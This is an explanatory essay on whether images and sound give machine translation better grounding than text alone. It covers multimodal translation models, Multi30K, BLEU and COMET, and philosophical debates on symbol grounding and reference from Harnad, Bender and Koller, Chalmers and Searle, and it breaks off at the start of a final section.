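# Whether pictures and sound ground machine translation better than text alone

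## Translation with and without pictures or sound, and what "grounding" means

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech from one human language into another. Sometimes the source sentence is ambiguous on its own. For example, "He is holding a bat" becomes "Il tient une batte" in French if the bat is a cricketer's, but "Il tient une chauve-souris" if it is the flying animal. Either a neighbouring sentence about an umpire or a photograph of the man would resolve the ambiguity.

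Text-only machine translation takes only the written source sentence as input, with or without the surrounding text. Multimodal translation adds an image, a video or a recording. *The case for evaluating multimodal translation models on text datasets* (Vijayan, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) points out that subtitling is an obvious use for it, since the film is already available. The paper also gives other examples like the bat, including "bank", which can mean a riverside or a financial institution, and "Get away from the float!", where German needs "Schwimmer" for a float in the water and "Festwagen" for a float in a parade. These ambiguities are visually dependent, meaning that they affect the translation, the text doesn't resolve them, and the picture does. "He is holding a bat" also leaves open whether the bat is wood or aluminium, but that doesn't affect the translation because the French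 word "batte" covers both.

Supporters of adding pictures usually claim that they do more than help with a few awkward nouns. They hold that pictures and sounds *ground* words, or tie them to the things they stand for, and that a system with only text cannot have this. That argument contains several different ideas, and separating them requires knowing roughly how a translation system works and what people mean by "grounding".

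### How a text-only system learns to translate

The raw material is parallel text: sentences in one language, each beside a human translation. Parliamentary proceedings and United Nations documents supply a good deal of it, and web crawls supply more. English and French have millions of such pairs, while many smaller languages have a few thousand or fewer, according to Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*. The system cuts each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to estimate the probability of a translation $y$ given a source sentence $x$:

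$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the translation, $y_t$ is the token in position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The system writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the whole source sentence and the French already written. During training, an algorithm compares the system's prediction at each position with the token the human translator used, then adjusts the system's parameters to make that token a little more probable.

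Under the formula, once the system has written "Il tient une", it divides the probability for "bat" between "batte" and "chauve-souris" based only on its training data. If the people who hold bats in that data are mostly sportsmen, the system will favour "batte", which will usually be right. It will be wrong when the man has caught an animal in his attic, because its input doesn't show which kind of bat he is holding.

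Inside the system, every token is a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as a position in a space with many dimensions. The system learns these numbers during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a philosophical paper about language models, connect this method with an old idea in linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors, so the vector for "dog" is close to the one for "puppy" and far from the one for "parliament". The information is in the distances between vectors, and a person can seldom read any meaning from a single number in the list.

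A word's vector also has to change with its sentence, because "bat" beside "umpire" should differ from "bat" beside "cave". In the transformer, the standard design since 2017, a mechanism called attention does this work:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The system compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, divides the results by the square root of $d_k$ (the length of a key) and turns them into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights to get the token's new vector. If "umpire" gets a large weight, the new vector for "bat" draws heavily on the value for "umpire". In a classic translation system, both the encoder and the decoder work this way. The encoder produces context-sensitive vectors for the source sentence, and the decoder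 attends to them as it writes the translation.

Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, keep only the decoder half and learn by predicting the next token in enormous quantities of ordinary text. Stap attributes their translation ability to fragments of bilingual text in that material, and further training on paired sentences improves it. Although they learn differently, language models that take only text face the same problem as the older systems in the example of the man and his bat.

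### How a picture or a recording gets in

An image encoder is a neural network that converts a picture's pixels into vectors, either one for the whole picture or one for each patch. Many translation researchers never trained their own. For its competition on multimodal translation, WMT's *Shared Task* (2018), the Conference on Machine Translation supplied vectors from an existing network, ResNet-50, which teams could use instead of the photographs.

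The translation model then combines the picture's vectors with those of the words. One way is to place the image patches alongside the words and let attention run over both, so that "bat" can draw on the patch showing wings just as it draws on the word "umpire". Another is to use a gate, as in Gated Fusion, a model tested by Vijayan and colleagues, where learned gating matrices set how much weight the image gets relative to the text. The picture can shift the probabilities of "batte" and "chauve-souris" if the gate is open, but the model translates from the text alone if it is shut. Training does not directly favour either outcome, because it rewards the right French token however the model arrived at it.

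Vision-language models are more general. They are trained on images and text together, so they can take both as input, and translation is only one of their uses. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe these models as encoding words and pictures as vectors in a single space. One way to achieve this is to train the model on many image-caption pairs, some genuine and some shuffled, to tell which pairs belong together. Photographs of dogs and captions about dogs then end up near each other because they often occur together, which is much the same reason that "dog" and "puppy" end up near each other in a text-only model.

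Models process sound in a similar way. A speech encoder cuts a recording into short slices and turns them into vectors, which can keep information that a transcript usually leaves out, such as stress and tone of voice.

### Multi30K, BLEU and COMET

Research on translation with pictures grew largely around one collection, *Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and colleagues, 2016). It has 31,014 photographs from photo-sharing websites, each with existing English captions and a German translation of one of them. It also has 155,070 German captions that other people wrote from the pictures without seeing the English. Elliott, Frank and colleagues hoped that pictures would help systems with ambiguous text and with words missing from their vocabulary. Researchers usually use 29,000 of the translated captions for training, 1,014 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. French translations followed in 2017 and Czech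 ones in 2018.

The captions are short and plain. "Brick layers constructing a wall" is typical. The English captions sent for translation average about twelve words, compared with 34 for the newspaper sentences in one of the standard text-only tests that Vijayan and colleagues used. Few captions contain an ambiguous word like "bat". *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017), the report on that year's competition, therefore introduced a separate test set of 461 images whose captions contain ambiguities that the organisers expected a picture to help resolve.

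To compare systems, researchers need a score. The oldest in common use is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, put forward in 2002 as a quick and cheap understudy for human judges. It counts how many of the word sequences in the system's output also occur in a reference translation by a human:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right)$$

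$p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, for $n$ from 1 to 4. A word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by printing "une" over and over. BP penalizes output shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. On that scale, good English–German systems score a little over 40 on the 2016 Multi30K test.

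Suppose the reference is "Il tient une chauve-souris" and the system writes "Il tient une batte". Three of the four words match, as do two of the three pairs and one of the two triples. The only four-word sequence doesn't match, but BLEU pools its counts over the entire test set. A thousand captions of eleven words contain about 11,000 words and 8,000 four-word sequences, and a wrong noun affects one of those words and at most four of those sequences. A system could therefore mistranslate "bat" and a handful of other nouns with little effect on its score.

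COMET is a neural network that Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained to predict human judgments of translations. It turns the source sentence, the system's output and the reference each into a vector, then computes a score from the vectors and the differences between them. Rei and colleagues trained versions on several kinds of judgment: how much editing a translation needed, how many errors an annotator marked and how serious they were, and which of two translations people rated higher. On English–German pairs from a 2019 competition, the version trained on rankings had a correlation of 0.427 with human preferences, compared with 0.248 for BLEU. By the formula they used, this means COMET picked the translation people preferred about 71 percent of the time and BLEU about 62 percent.

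Neither score takes the picture as input. If the photograph shows an animal, BLEU and COMET can register this only through the word "chauve-souris" in the reference, and a reference has that word only if the translator knew about the animal. (The professionals who put Multi30K's training captions into German worked from the text alone.)

### Five things people mean by "grounding"

In the broad sense, grounding is whatever connects a word, or some state inside a system, to something other than more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière found that the term is used for five different notions, one of which does not fit this broad sense. An example using the word "dog" makes the five easier to tell apart.

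Referential grounding is the relation that makes the word "dog" about actual dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it as whatever connects a representation to a thing or property in the world. Maps and thoughts can have it as well as words. When someone worries that the dog has got out, for example, the worry is about the animal, wherever it is.

Sensorimotor grounding links representations within a single system. The system's representation of the word "dog" connects to its representations of how dogs look and sound, or of the movement of throwing a stick for one. A vision-language model whose vector for "dog" is close to its vectors for photographs of dogs has at least a modest version of this grounding, while a text-only model has none.

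A text-only model does have plenty of relational grounding. "Dog" connects to "pet", "furry" and "bark", and anyone who accepts that Rex is a dog can infer that Rex is an animal. On this view, a word gets at least part of its meaning from its relations to other words. Unlike the other kinds of grounding, this one ties words to words. Linguists still call it grounding because a learner can pick up a good deal about a word this way.

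Communicative grounding happens in conversation. One neighbour says "the dog is in the garden again", the other asks "the terrier?", and after a moment they both have the same dog in mind, which makes it part of their common ground. They may also need to agree on whether a dingo counts as a dog. Epistemic grounding connects the word "dog" to an entry in a store of information that a program can look up before it answers, such as a veterinary database of breeds, their weights and their usual complaints.

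There is little dispute about the boundaries between the kinds of grounding. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026), a critique of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, uses the same five kinds and agrees that only referential grounding connects directly to things in the world. The disagreement is about how a machine could acquire referential grounding.

### Three claims

The claim that pictures or sound ground machine translation better than text alone can mean three things. The context claim is that a picture or sound accompanying a sentence helps a system choose the right translation. The learning claim is that training with pictures or sound gives a system better representations of words, and that the benefit remains when the system later gets only text. The reference claim is that pictures or sound make a system's words refer to things in the world, and that text alone cannot.

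The context claim does not need the word "grounding", because it makes no difference whether a clue comes from a photograph or the next sentence. The learning claim is about the usefulness of sensorimotor grounding. Only the reference claim is about referential grounding. The claim is that pictures supply reference and text alone does not, so it fails if either part is false. The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) defends the view that text can be enough. The reference claim also does not amount to saying that a machine understands French or is conscious. In a blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system's internal states could represent things without the system having a mind.

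Any one of the three claims could be true of a system without the others being true, though people tend to assert them together. For example, an engineer could attach a small image classifier with two outputs, A and B, to a trained text-only translator, and add a rule that prints "chauve-souris" when the English sentence contains "bat" and the classifier outputs A. The translations would improve, so the context claim would hold for this system. But the translator's word vectors would be unchanged. Training with images would have done nothing for them, and the rule would not connect them to real animals if they had no such connection before.

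Suppose a translation system has seen the word "wolfhound" in only three sentences, too few to learn a good vector for it. During training it also learns to match captions to photographs, and because wolfhounds look like other dogs, its vector for "wolfhound" moves towards "dog". It then translates sentences about wolfhounds better from text alone, as the learning claim predicts. The translation part of the system also has a gate that controls how much it uses pictures, but training has left the gate closed, so a photograph of a bat doesn't change its French translation. Someone who thinks that patterns among words can never connect a word to an actual dog may well say the same about patterns among pixels. On that view, the photographs have helped the system learn which words are similar, but its words still don't refer to anything.

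In the remaining combination, the reference claim is true even though pictures improve no translation and no test result. Two systems could produce the same translations of every sentence, with or without a photograph, and so get the same BLEU and COMET scores. They could also do equally well on every test of what they know about words, although one learned from text alone and the other from text and camera images of dogs. If a word can be about dogs only when the system has had the right kind of causal contact with them, and the camera provides this contact but text does not, then "dog" is about dogs in the second system and about nothing in the first. One could insist that being about dogs is itself an improvement in the representation, but that would make the learning claim true by definition, so "better" in that claim has to mean better at some task.

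## The argument that meaning needs the senses, and the objections to it

The reference claim draws on an argument much older than multimodal translation, which usually goes like this:

1. Words explained only by other words never reach things.
2. A text-only system has only words.
3. So its words have no meaning of their own.
4. Perception would supply what is missing.

The phrase "of their own" is there because people understand what these systems write. A French reader can understand "Il tient une chauve-souris" whatever produced it. According to the argument, that meaning comes from the reader, much as the meaning of a book is in people's heads and not in its paper. The third line doesn't follow from the first two without a further assumption. The first two imply that the system's words aren't connected to things, which makes the words meaningless only if a word needs such a connection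 to mean anything. Some critics reject that assumption, while others accept it but deny that text leaves a system with nothing but words.

### The Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more characters to look up. This is very hard, although people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it, because they already speak a language and know how the world works. Harnad thinks learning Chinese as a *first* language this way would be impossible, since the learner would circle through the dictionary forever without finding out what anything meant. He adds in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would make no difference, which extends the argument to language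 models, because they train on something close to a whole literature.

Harnad wrote about symbol systems, which are programs that manipulate tokens using explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. He thought neural networks escaped the symbol grounding problem because they are not symbol systems. Today's language models are neural networks, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think a similar difficulty arises for vectors, which they call the "vector grounding problem".

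Harnad proposed grounding words in two kinds of inner representation. Iconic representations are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing icons, a creature can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. It can't tell from icons alone whether an animal is a horse or a mule, because there are too many icons and they shade into one another. For that it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from icons paired with names, which is roughly what image classifiers do now.

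Once "horse" and "stripes" are each linked to such a detector, other words can be defined in terms of them. Someone who has never seen a zebra but knows that it is a horse with stripes can recognise one at first sight, so "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words. Harnad thought the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way.

Harnad did not think that perception was enough for meaning, however. An icon of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, he wrote, and a detector that outputs "horse" in front of horses has only sorted its inputs. Meaning also requires names that can combine into statements, such as the one about zebras. In another footnote, Harnad says that symbol grounding is a problem for modeling minds, not for artificial intelligence in general. If symbols alone can do a job, there is no reason to demand that they have meaning of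 their own. His example is an automated dictionary, which is closely related to a translation system. He did suspect that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but his argument does not imply that an ungrounded system must translate badly.

### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller rebuilt the argument for language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

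$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents. A pair $(e, i)$ belongs to the relation $M$ if a speaker can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$, and understanding means recovering $i$ from $e$. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model that only learns to predict text is trained on members of $E$ but none of $I$, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn $M$.

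They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at statistics and eventually predicts B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well, but struggles when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. It doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to and couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, so it replies with something B often said to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus must fail here, because the task requires mapping words onto things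 in the world.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, what someone chased by a bear should do with only some sticks. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to go back to civilization and get a gun. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other contained no number. Bender and Koller argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model.

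That prediction was wrong. Current models do far harder arithmetic and give sensible advice when told about a bear and two sticks. Many have also trained on images, but that can't be the explanation, because a text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardized exams as the version with images, according to the philosopher David Chalmers's address *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). Bender and Koller had reasoned that because people constantly find new things to say, the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only match new messages to old ones, but text-only models evidently do more than that.

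Bender and Koller's octopus argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They explicitly exempt systems trained further on tasks in which people have marked how pieces of text relate to each other, and today's chatbots get a great deal of further training, including on human ratings of their answers. One could defend the argument by pointing to this limit, but it would then not apply to most of the systems people use, including systems that have never processed an image.

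The part of the argument that did not depend on a test survives the objections. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a link to something outside language, and on that definition a system exposed only to language has no access to meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls this proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not under others. A text-only system also still can't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, because nobody can show it the row. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which rejects the octopus test, treats this as a separate matter, holding that text is obviously enough for knowing how words relate but obviously not enough for acting in the world. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about which of these counts as "understanding". About half of the respondents to a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand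 language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Bender and Koller considered translation systems that researchers had built by 2018 from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They wrote that if such systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If so, an improvement in translation can't show that a system's words have gained meaning, even if a photograph caused the improvement.

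They also doubted that photographs would help unless something connected them to the words. In another of their thought experiments, a model trained on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with no link between the two, has no way to work out how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They accept, however, that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the other data captures what speakers intend.

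### Could something think without ever having sensed?

The idea that meaning needs perception is related to an older idea about thought. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. Two centuries earlier, Avicenna had imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna argued that this man would still affirm that he exists.

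Chalmers sides with Avicenna against the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He defines sensing broadly, as input from the environment, sensory experience or picture-like representation, which makes the thesis harder to refute. He needs only one possible exception, and he proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to see, hear, feel or even imagine a sight or a sound. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

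Even if people can conceive of thinking without the senses, it might be impossible, because thinking could turn out to have a hidden nature that involves them. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but there can't be any, because hydrogen turned out to be part of what water is. Chalmers considers several theories that would imply that thinking involves the senses in this way, and he gives each a similar answer.

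Strong concept empiricism is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or representation. Chalmers grants this for "red" but finds it much less plausible for "two". He reports that the psychological evidence on abstract domains such as mathematics strongly favours representations that belong to no particular sense. He adds that evidence about people could not settle the matter for machines, because a machine's concepts might lack a sensory basis even if all human concepts had one. He notes that Lawrence Barsalou, a leading concept empiricist, allows for this.

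Strong externalism is the theory that all thought depends partly on relations to the thinker's environment. Its best-known support is the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. When someone there says "water", she is talking about XYZ, even if neither she nor her double on Earth knows any chemistry. Chalmers accepts that thoughts about water therefore depend on the environment. He also accepts Tyler Burge's argument that even the concept "two" can depend on it, when a thinker relies on other speakers for what the word means. But neither argument shows that a concept must get its content this way, so neither rules out a solitary thinker who works out that two plus two is four.

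Chalmers says much the same about theories on which all thinking involves tools, the body or movement, since the arguments for them show at most that some thinking does. He calls his own arguments quick and far from conclusive. An empiricist could reply that the pure thinker seems conceivable only because nobody has had to explain how it acquired the concept of the number one. Still, the empiricist would then have to explain what arithmetic takes from the senses.

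A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and itself, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. Chalmers says it could not think about Barack Obama or water, except under a description such as "the person with such-and-such characteristics", because having those concepts arguably requires a causal connection to Obama or to water.

Chalmers then supposes that the thinker can receive and produce sentences, still without sight, hearing or touch. It reads that Obama was president from 2009 to 2017 and comes from Hawaii, and it starts using the name. It can now think about Obama, much as people come to think about politicians they have only read about. The text supplies the causal connection that was missing, since people wrote "Obama" partly because of Obama. Text connects the thinker's use of "water" to water in the same way.

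Chalmers argues that some concepts, such as "red", can't be fully grasped without sensory experience. He uses the thought experiment of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour without having seen any. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably, but she relies on other speakers for part of its meaning and doesn't fully have the concept until she leaves the room. The same limit applies to "painful" and "loud", to words for bodily actions such as dancing, and arguably to words for space. This limit on grasping a concept need not show in translations. Mary could learn that "red" is "rouge" in French, and presumably also when a French speaker would say "roux" instead.

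Chalmers claims that a lack of senses would not stop language models from thinking, but he does not claim that they think. In slides for a debate at New York University, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he answered "no" for thinking and understanding in general and "yes" for some sorts of them. His answer to whether current models understand was "mu", the Zen reply that rejects the question.

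### Inheriting reference from other speakers

Chalmers's remark that text carries a causal connection to Obama is the central idea of *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023). The paper starts with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. Then Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. He has read one sentence about Giuseppe Peano, and it was wrong, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano. His "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only real belief about the man fits Gödel and he couldn't tell the two apart.

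Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she says something false, because her word "beech" refers to whatever the experts call a beech. Referring to a thing seems to require neither knowledge of it nor contact with it.

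If this is right, it is misleading to say that a text-only system has only words, as though its training text were mere marks. Mandelkern and Linzen describe the text as "forms with particular histories of referential use". The system cannot inspect those histories, but Luke can't either. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the relevant community, which they leave open, although they point out that models converse in ordinary ways and so seem much more like Luke than like the ants.

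The most serious objection is that models may lack the intention that reference requires. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as whoever they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the necessary intention must be very slight, because small children refer to things without any thoughts about reference or communities. They see no clear argument for or against models having such an intention.

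In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) think there is a clear argument that the outputs of language models lack meaning. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes the object there is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so what she meant by "bat" must depend on her intention and not on what her listeners would naturally assume. They argue that a language model has no such intention, even an implicit one, because its tokens often don't correspond to words, it learns only to predict the next token, and the letters "bat" get the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.

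The point about vectors is wrong, or at least incomplete, because "bat" starts out with one vector but attention then adjusts it to the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about a sentence with no context. "A bat is stuck in the window" gives a text-only system the same input whichever object Sita had in mind. The system may therefore not know what she meant, but this doesn't show that its words mean nothing.

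Translation also looks better on their account than chatbots do. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the copier preserves it. They deny that chatbots preserve meaning in this way, and argue from an imagined community whose language looks exactly like English but whose words mean quite different things. A model trained on that community's text would end up the same as one trained on English, so its outputs are not sensitive to meaning. A system trained on parallel text would end up different. If "bat" had meant a spoon, human translators would have written "cuillère", and the system would have learned to write it too. If the French words had changed their meanings along with the English ones, the system would have stayed the same, so it is sensitive to whether two words share a meaning but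 not to what that meaning is. A correct machine translation of a sentence that a person wrote and meant can therefore reasonably be said to inherit its meaning, whether or not the system intends anything.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word must refer to something to have meaning. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although there are presumably none, and "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be any. Ordinary objects are also a problem for the assumption. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record, and future ones might sprout wings and fly the letter to its destination. People recognise these as stamps without having considered every case in advance, because they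 know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery.

On this view, a word's meaning is mostly its conceptual role, the way the concept behind it relates to other concepts. For example, $f = m \cdot a$ doesn't exactly define force, mass or acceleration, but it relates them to one another, and people can think with it without knowing what mass ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and absent for others.

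Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these roles because human concepts produced the text. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity caused those movements. Likewise, a model may be able to work back from sentences to some of the relations between the thoughts that produced them. Their evidence includes a kind of translation that troubled Bender and Koller, in which researchers line up the separately learned word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without knowing in advance which words match. This suggested to Bender and Koller that translation might not need meaning, but Piantadosi and Hill take it to show that the vectors already contain some.

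They accept that the octopus is missing something, since it doesn't know what a coconut looks like. But the word "water" had meaning for people before modern chemistry, who didn't know that water was H₂O. Discovering its composition added to an existing concept. In the same way, they argue, adding images to a language model would enrich the meanings its words already have.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that relations alone don't determine what is being related. For example, "A and B" is true when A and B are both true, and otherwise false. An AND gate, a simple electrical component, has the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, but its output doesn't mean "and". So something besides the pattern must give the word its meaning. This is a strong objection to the view that meaning is only structure. It is weaker against Piantadosi and Hill, who rely on a whole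 network of concepts rather than one connective, but they don't say what would stop a sufficiently complicated electrical panel from having the same network.

Someone could also accept Piantadosi and Hill's argument that "coconut" has a rich meaning for a text-only model, and still hold that the word isn't *about* coconuts until the model has seen one. Their argument therefore doesn't refute the reference claim, though if they are right, reference matters less than its defenders suppose. The view that words can inherit reference from a community threatens the claim more directly, because it implies that text can supply reference too.

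### Grounding that is indirect all the way down

In a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad replies to a correspondent who suggests that language models are grounded indirectly through other people's experiences, in the way that blind people know about colour from what sighted people tell them.

Harnad agrees that indirect grounding exists and that most words have only this kind. A word has direct grounding for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. With enough such words, a person can learn the others from definitions, as with "zebra". He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words could define everything else in a dictionary. But those 1,000 must be grounded in something other than words, or the learner is back to circling through the Chinese dictionary. Blind people have such a set, because they can touch, hear, taste and move. They understand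 what others tell them about colour by connecting it with their own experience. A text-only model has no directly grounded words, however much text it is trained on.

This exposes a weakness in the examples about Peano and beeches. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met people and knows what writing something down is. The woman who confuses elms with beeches has seen plenty of trees. Each of them borrows the reference of one word but knows thousands of others without borrowing, so these cases don't show that a speaker could borrow the reference of every word.

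Mandelkern and Linzen have an example that avoids this problem. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, through which he has learned to exchange messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined the community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. By Harnad's standard, Izzy has no grounded words. It is hard to say how much the example proves. Readers may credit Izzy with reference because he is human and clearly wants to get out, and neither is true of a language model.

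Some of the disagreement is about the word "grounding". Harnad uses it to mean the ability to recognise and handle things, and he says that Coelho Mollo and Millière, who ask what makes a representation be about a thing, are discussing something else. A text-only model clearly lacks the ability Harnad describes, but he and Mandelkern and Linzen disagree about whether its words can refer to things without it. Harnad's result that 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary does not show that a speaker with less direct grounding refers to nothing.

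### "Circumvented, not solved"

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) agree in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the text a model trains on is already meaningful. They argue that this lets the model get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people have connected the words to the world and the model uses the results.

They set this out with category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows between collections of things. A person with a question can find an answer by consulting what others have written and interpreting it:

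$$H \to C \to \text{Pred}(W)$$

$H$ contains people's situations, including what they know and want to know, $C$ is text by human authors, and $\text{Pred}(W)$ contains propositions about $W$, the ways the world might be. Someone who asks a language model takes a longer route:

$$H \to C' \to G \times C' \to O \to \text{Pred}(W)$$

The person writes a prompt, which becomes tokens ($C'$). The prompt goes to a trained model, one of the many possible models in $G$, and the model produces an output in $O$. The person then interprets the output as saying something about the world. For a given situation $h$, the answer is sound if every proposition that the person gets from the model is one that reliable human text would also have supported:

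$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

If someone asks a model what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is a sound but incomplete answer, since it leaves out water. An answer that includes soil is not sound.

People also have an arrow $x: H \to W$, which stands for direct experience. When someone writes that snow is white, she or somebody she relies on has seen snow. The model's route has no such arrow, and the human reader takes the last step, from output to propositions. According to Floridi and colleagues, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris *is* the capital of France. They say it has inherited the structure that human experience gave to the text, but "inheritance is not possession". They answer Piantadosi and Hill in the same way, granting that language models have systematic relations between their representations but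 arguing that in people such relations rest on experience and on being answerable to others for what one says.

The diagram illustrates this position but doesn't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues chose where to draw the arrows. They drew interpretation as something only people do, which is what their opponents deny. Similarly, in their reply to Piantadosi and Hill, they assert that human meaning involves more than conceptual role without giving the reason Piantadosi and Hill had asked for. Borrowing doesn't by itself rule out reference. Luke knew of Peano only from text, but he could still refer to him. The remaining difference is that Luke has experience of other things, which is Harnad's point again.

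The argument does explain why ungrounded systems can translate so well. If people who knew about bats wrote both the English text and its French translation, a system that learns how the two correspond will usually choose the right word, whether or not it understands what the word means.

It also weakens the idea that perception would supply what is missing, at least if "perception" means giving the system photographs. For Floridi and colleagues, a photograph is one more human-made representation. It joins the text in $C$, and a model that learns to connect "Paris" with a pattern of pixels has connected two representations. They extend this to today's robots, whose sensors also deliver only digital data. Harnad is more hopeful about robots. He would be ready to believe that a robot understood its words if, over a lifetime, it could recognise and handle things on its own as well as a person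 can. A caption translator that receives a photograph with each sentence falls far short of that, so two of the strongest defences of the argument against text-only systems give little support to the multimodal systems it is supposed to favour.

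## Whether images and sound connect a system's words to things

The last premise of the argument against text-only systems is that perception would supply what they lack. The philosopher John Searle rejected a version of that premise in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. He knows no Chinese and doesn't know that the characters are questions. Searle concluded that a computer running a question-answering program need not understand Chinese either, because it does only what he does.

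Critics replied that the computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera to see through and arms and legs to act with. This became known as the robot reply. Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know either fact. He learns no Chinese from the camera, because it only gives him more characters to look up. Searle added that anyone who asks for a camera has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

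A multimodal translator is in much the same position. It converts a photograph of a bat into vectors, then multiplies and adds them like any others.

Searle's answer, though, is about understanding rather than reference. Even if the man in the room doesn't know that the camera is pointing at a bat, the characters it sends him could still be about the bat. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish Searle's question, whether a system understands, from Harnad's, whether its symbols have meaning of their own regardless of what the system understands. Deciding whether a camera gives the symbols something to refer to requires a theory of reference.

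### A photograph typed out as numbers

A text-only model could be given a photograph as text that lists the red, green and blue values of every pixel, row by row. If pictures connect words to things, it would be odd for that connection to disappear when the picture is written as numbers.

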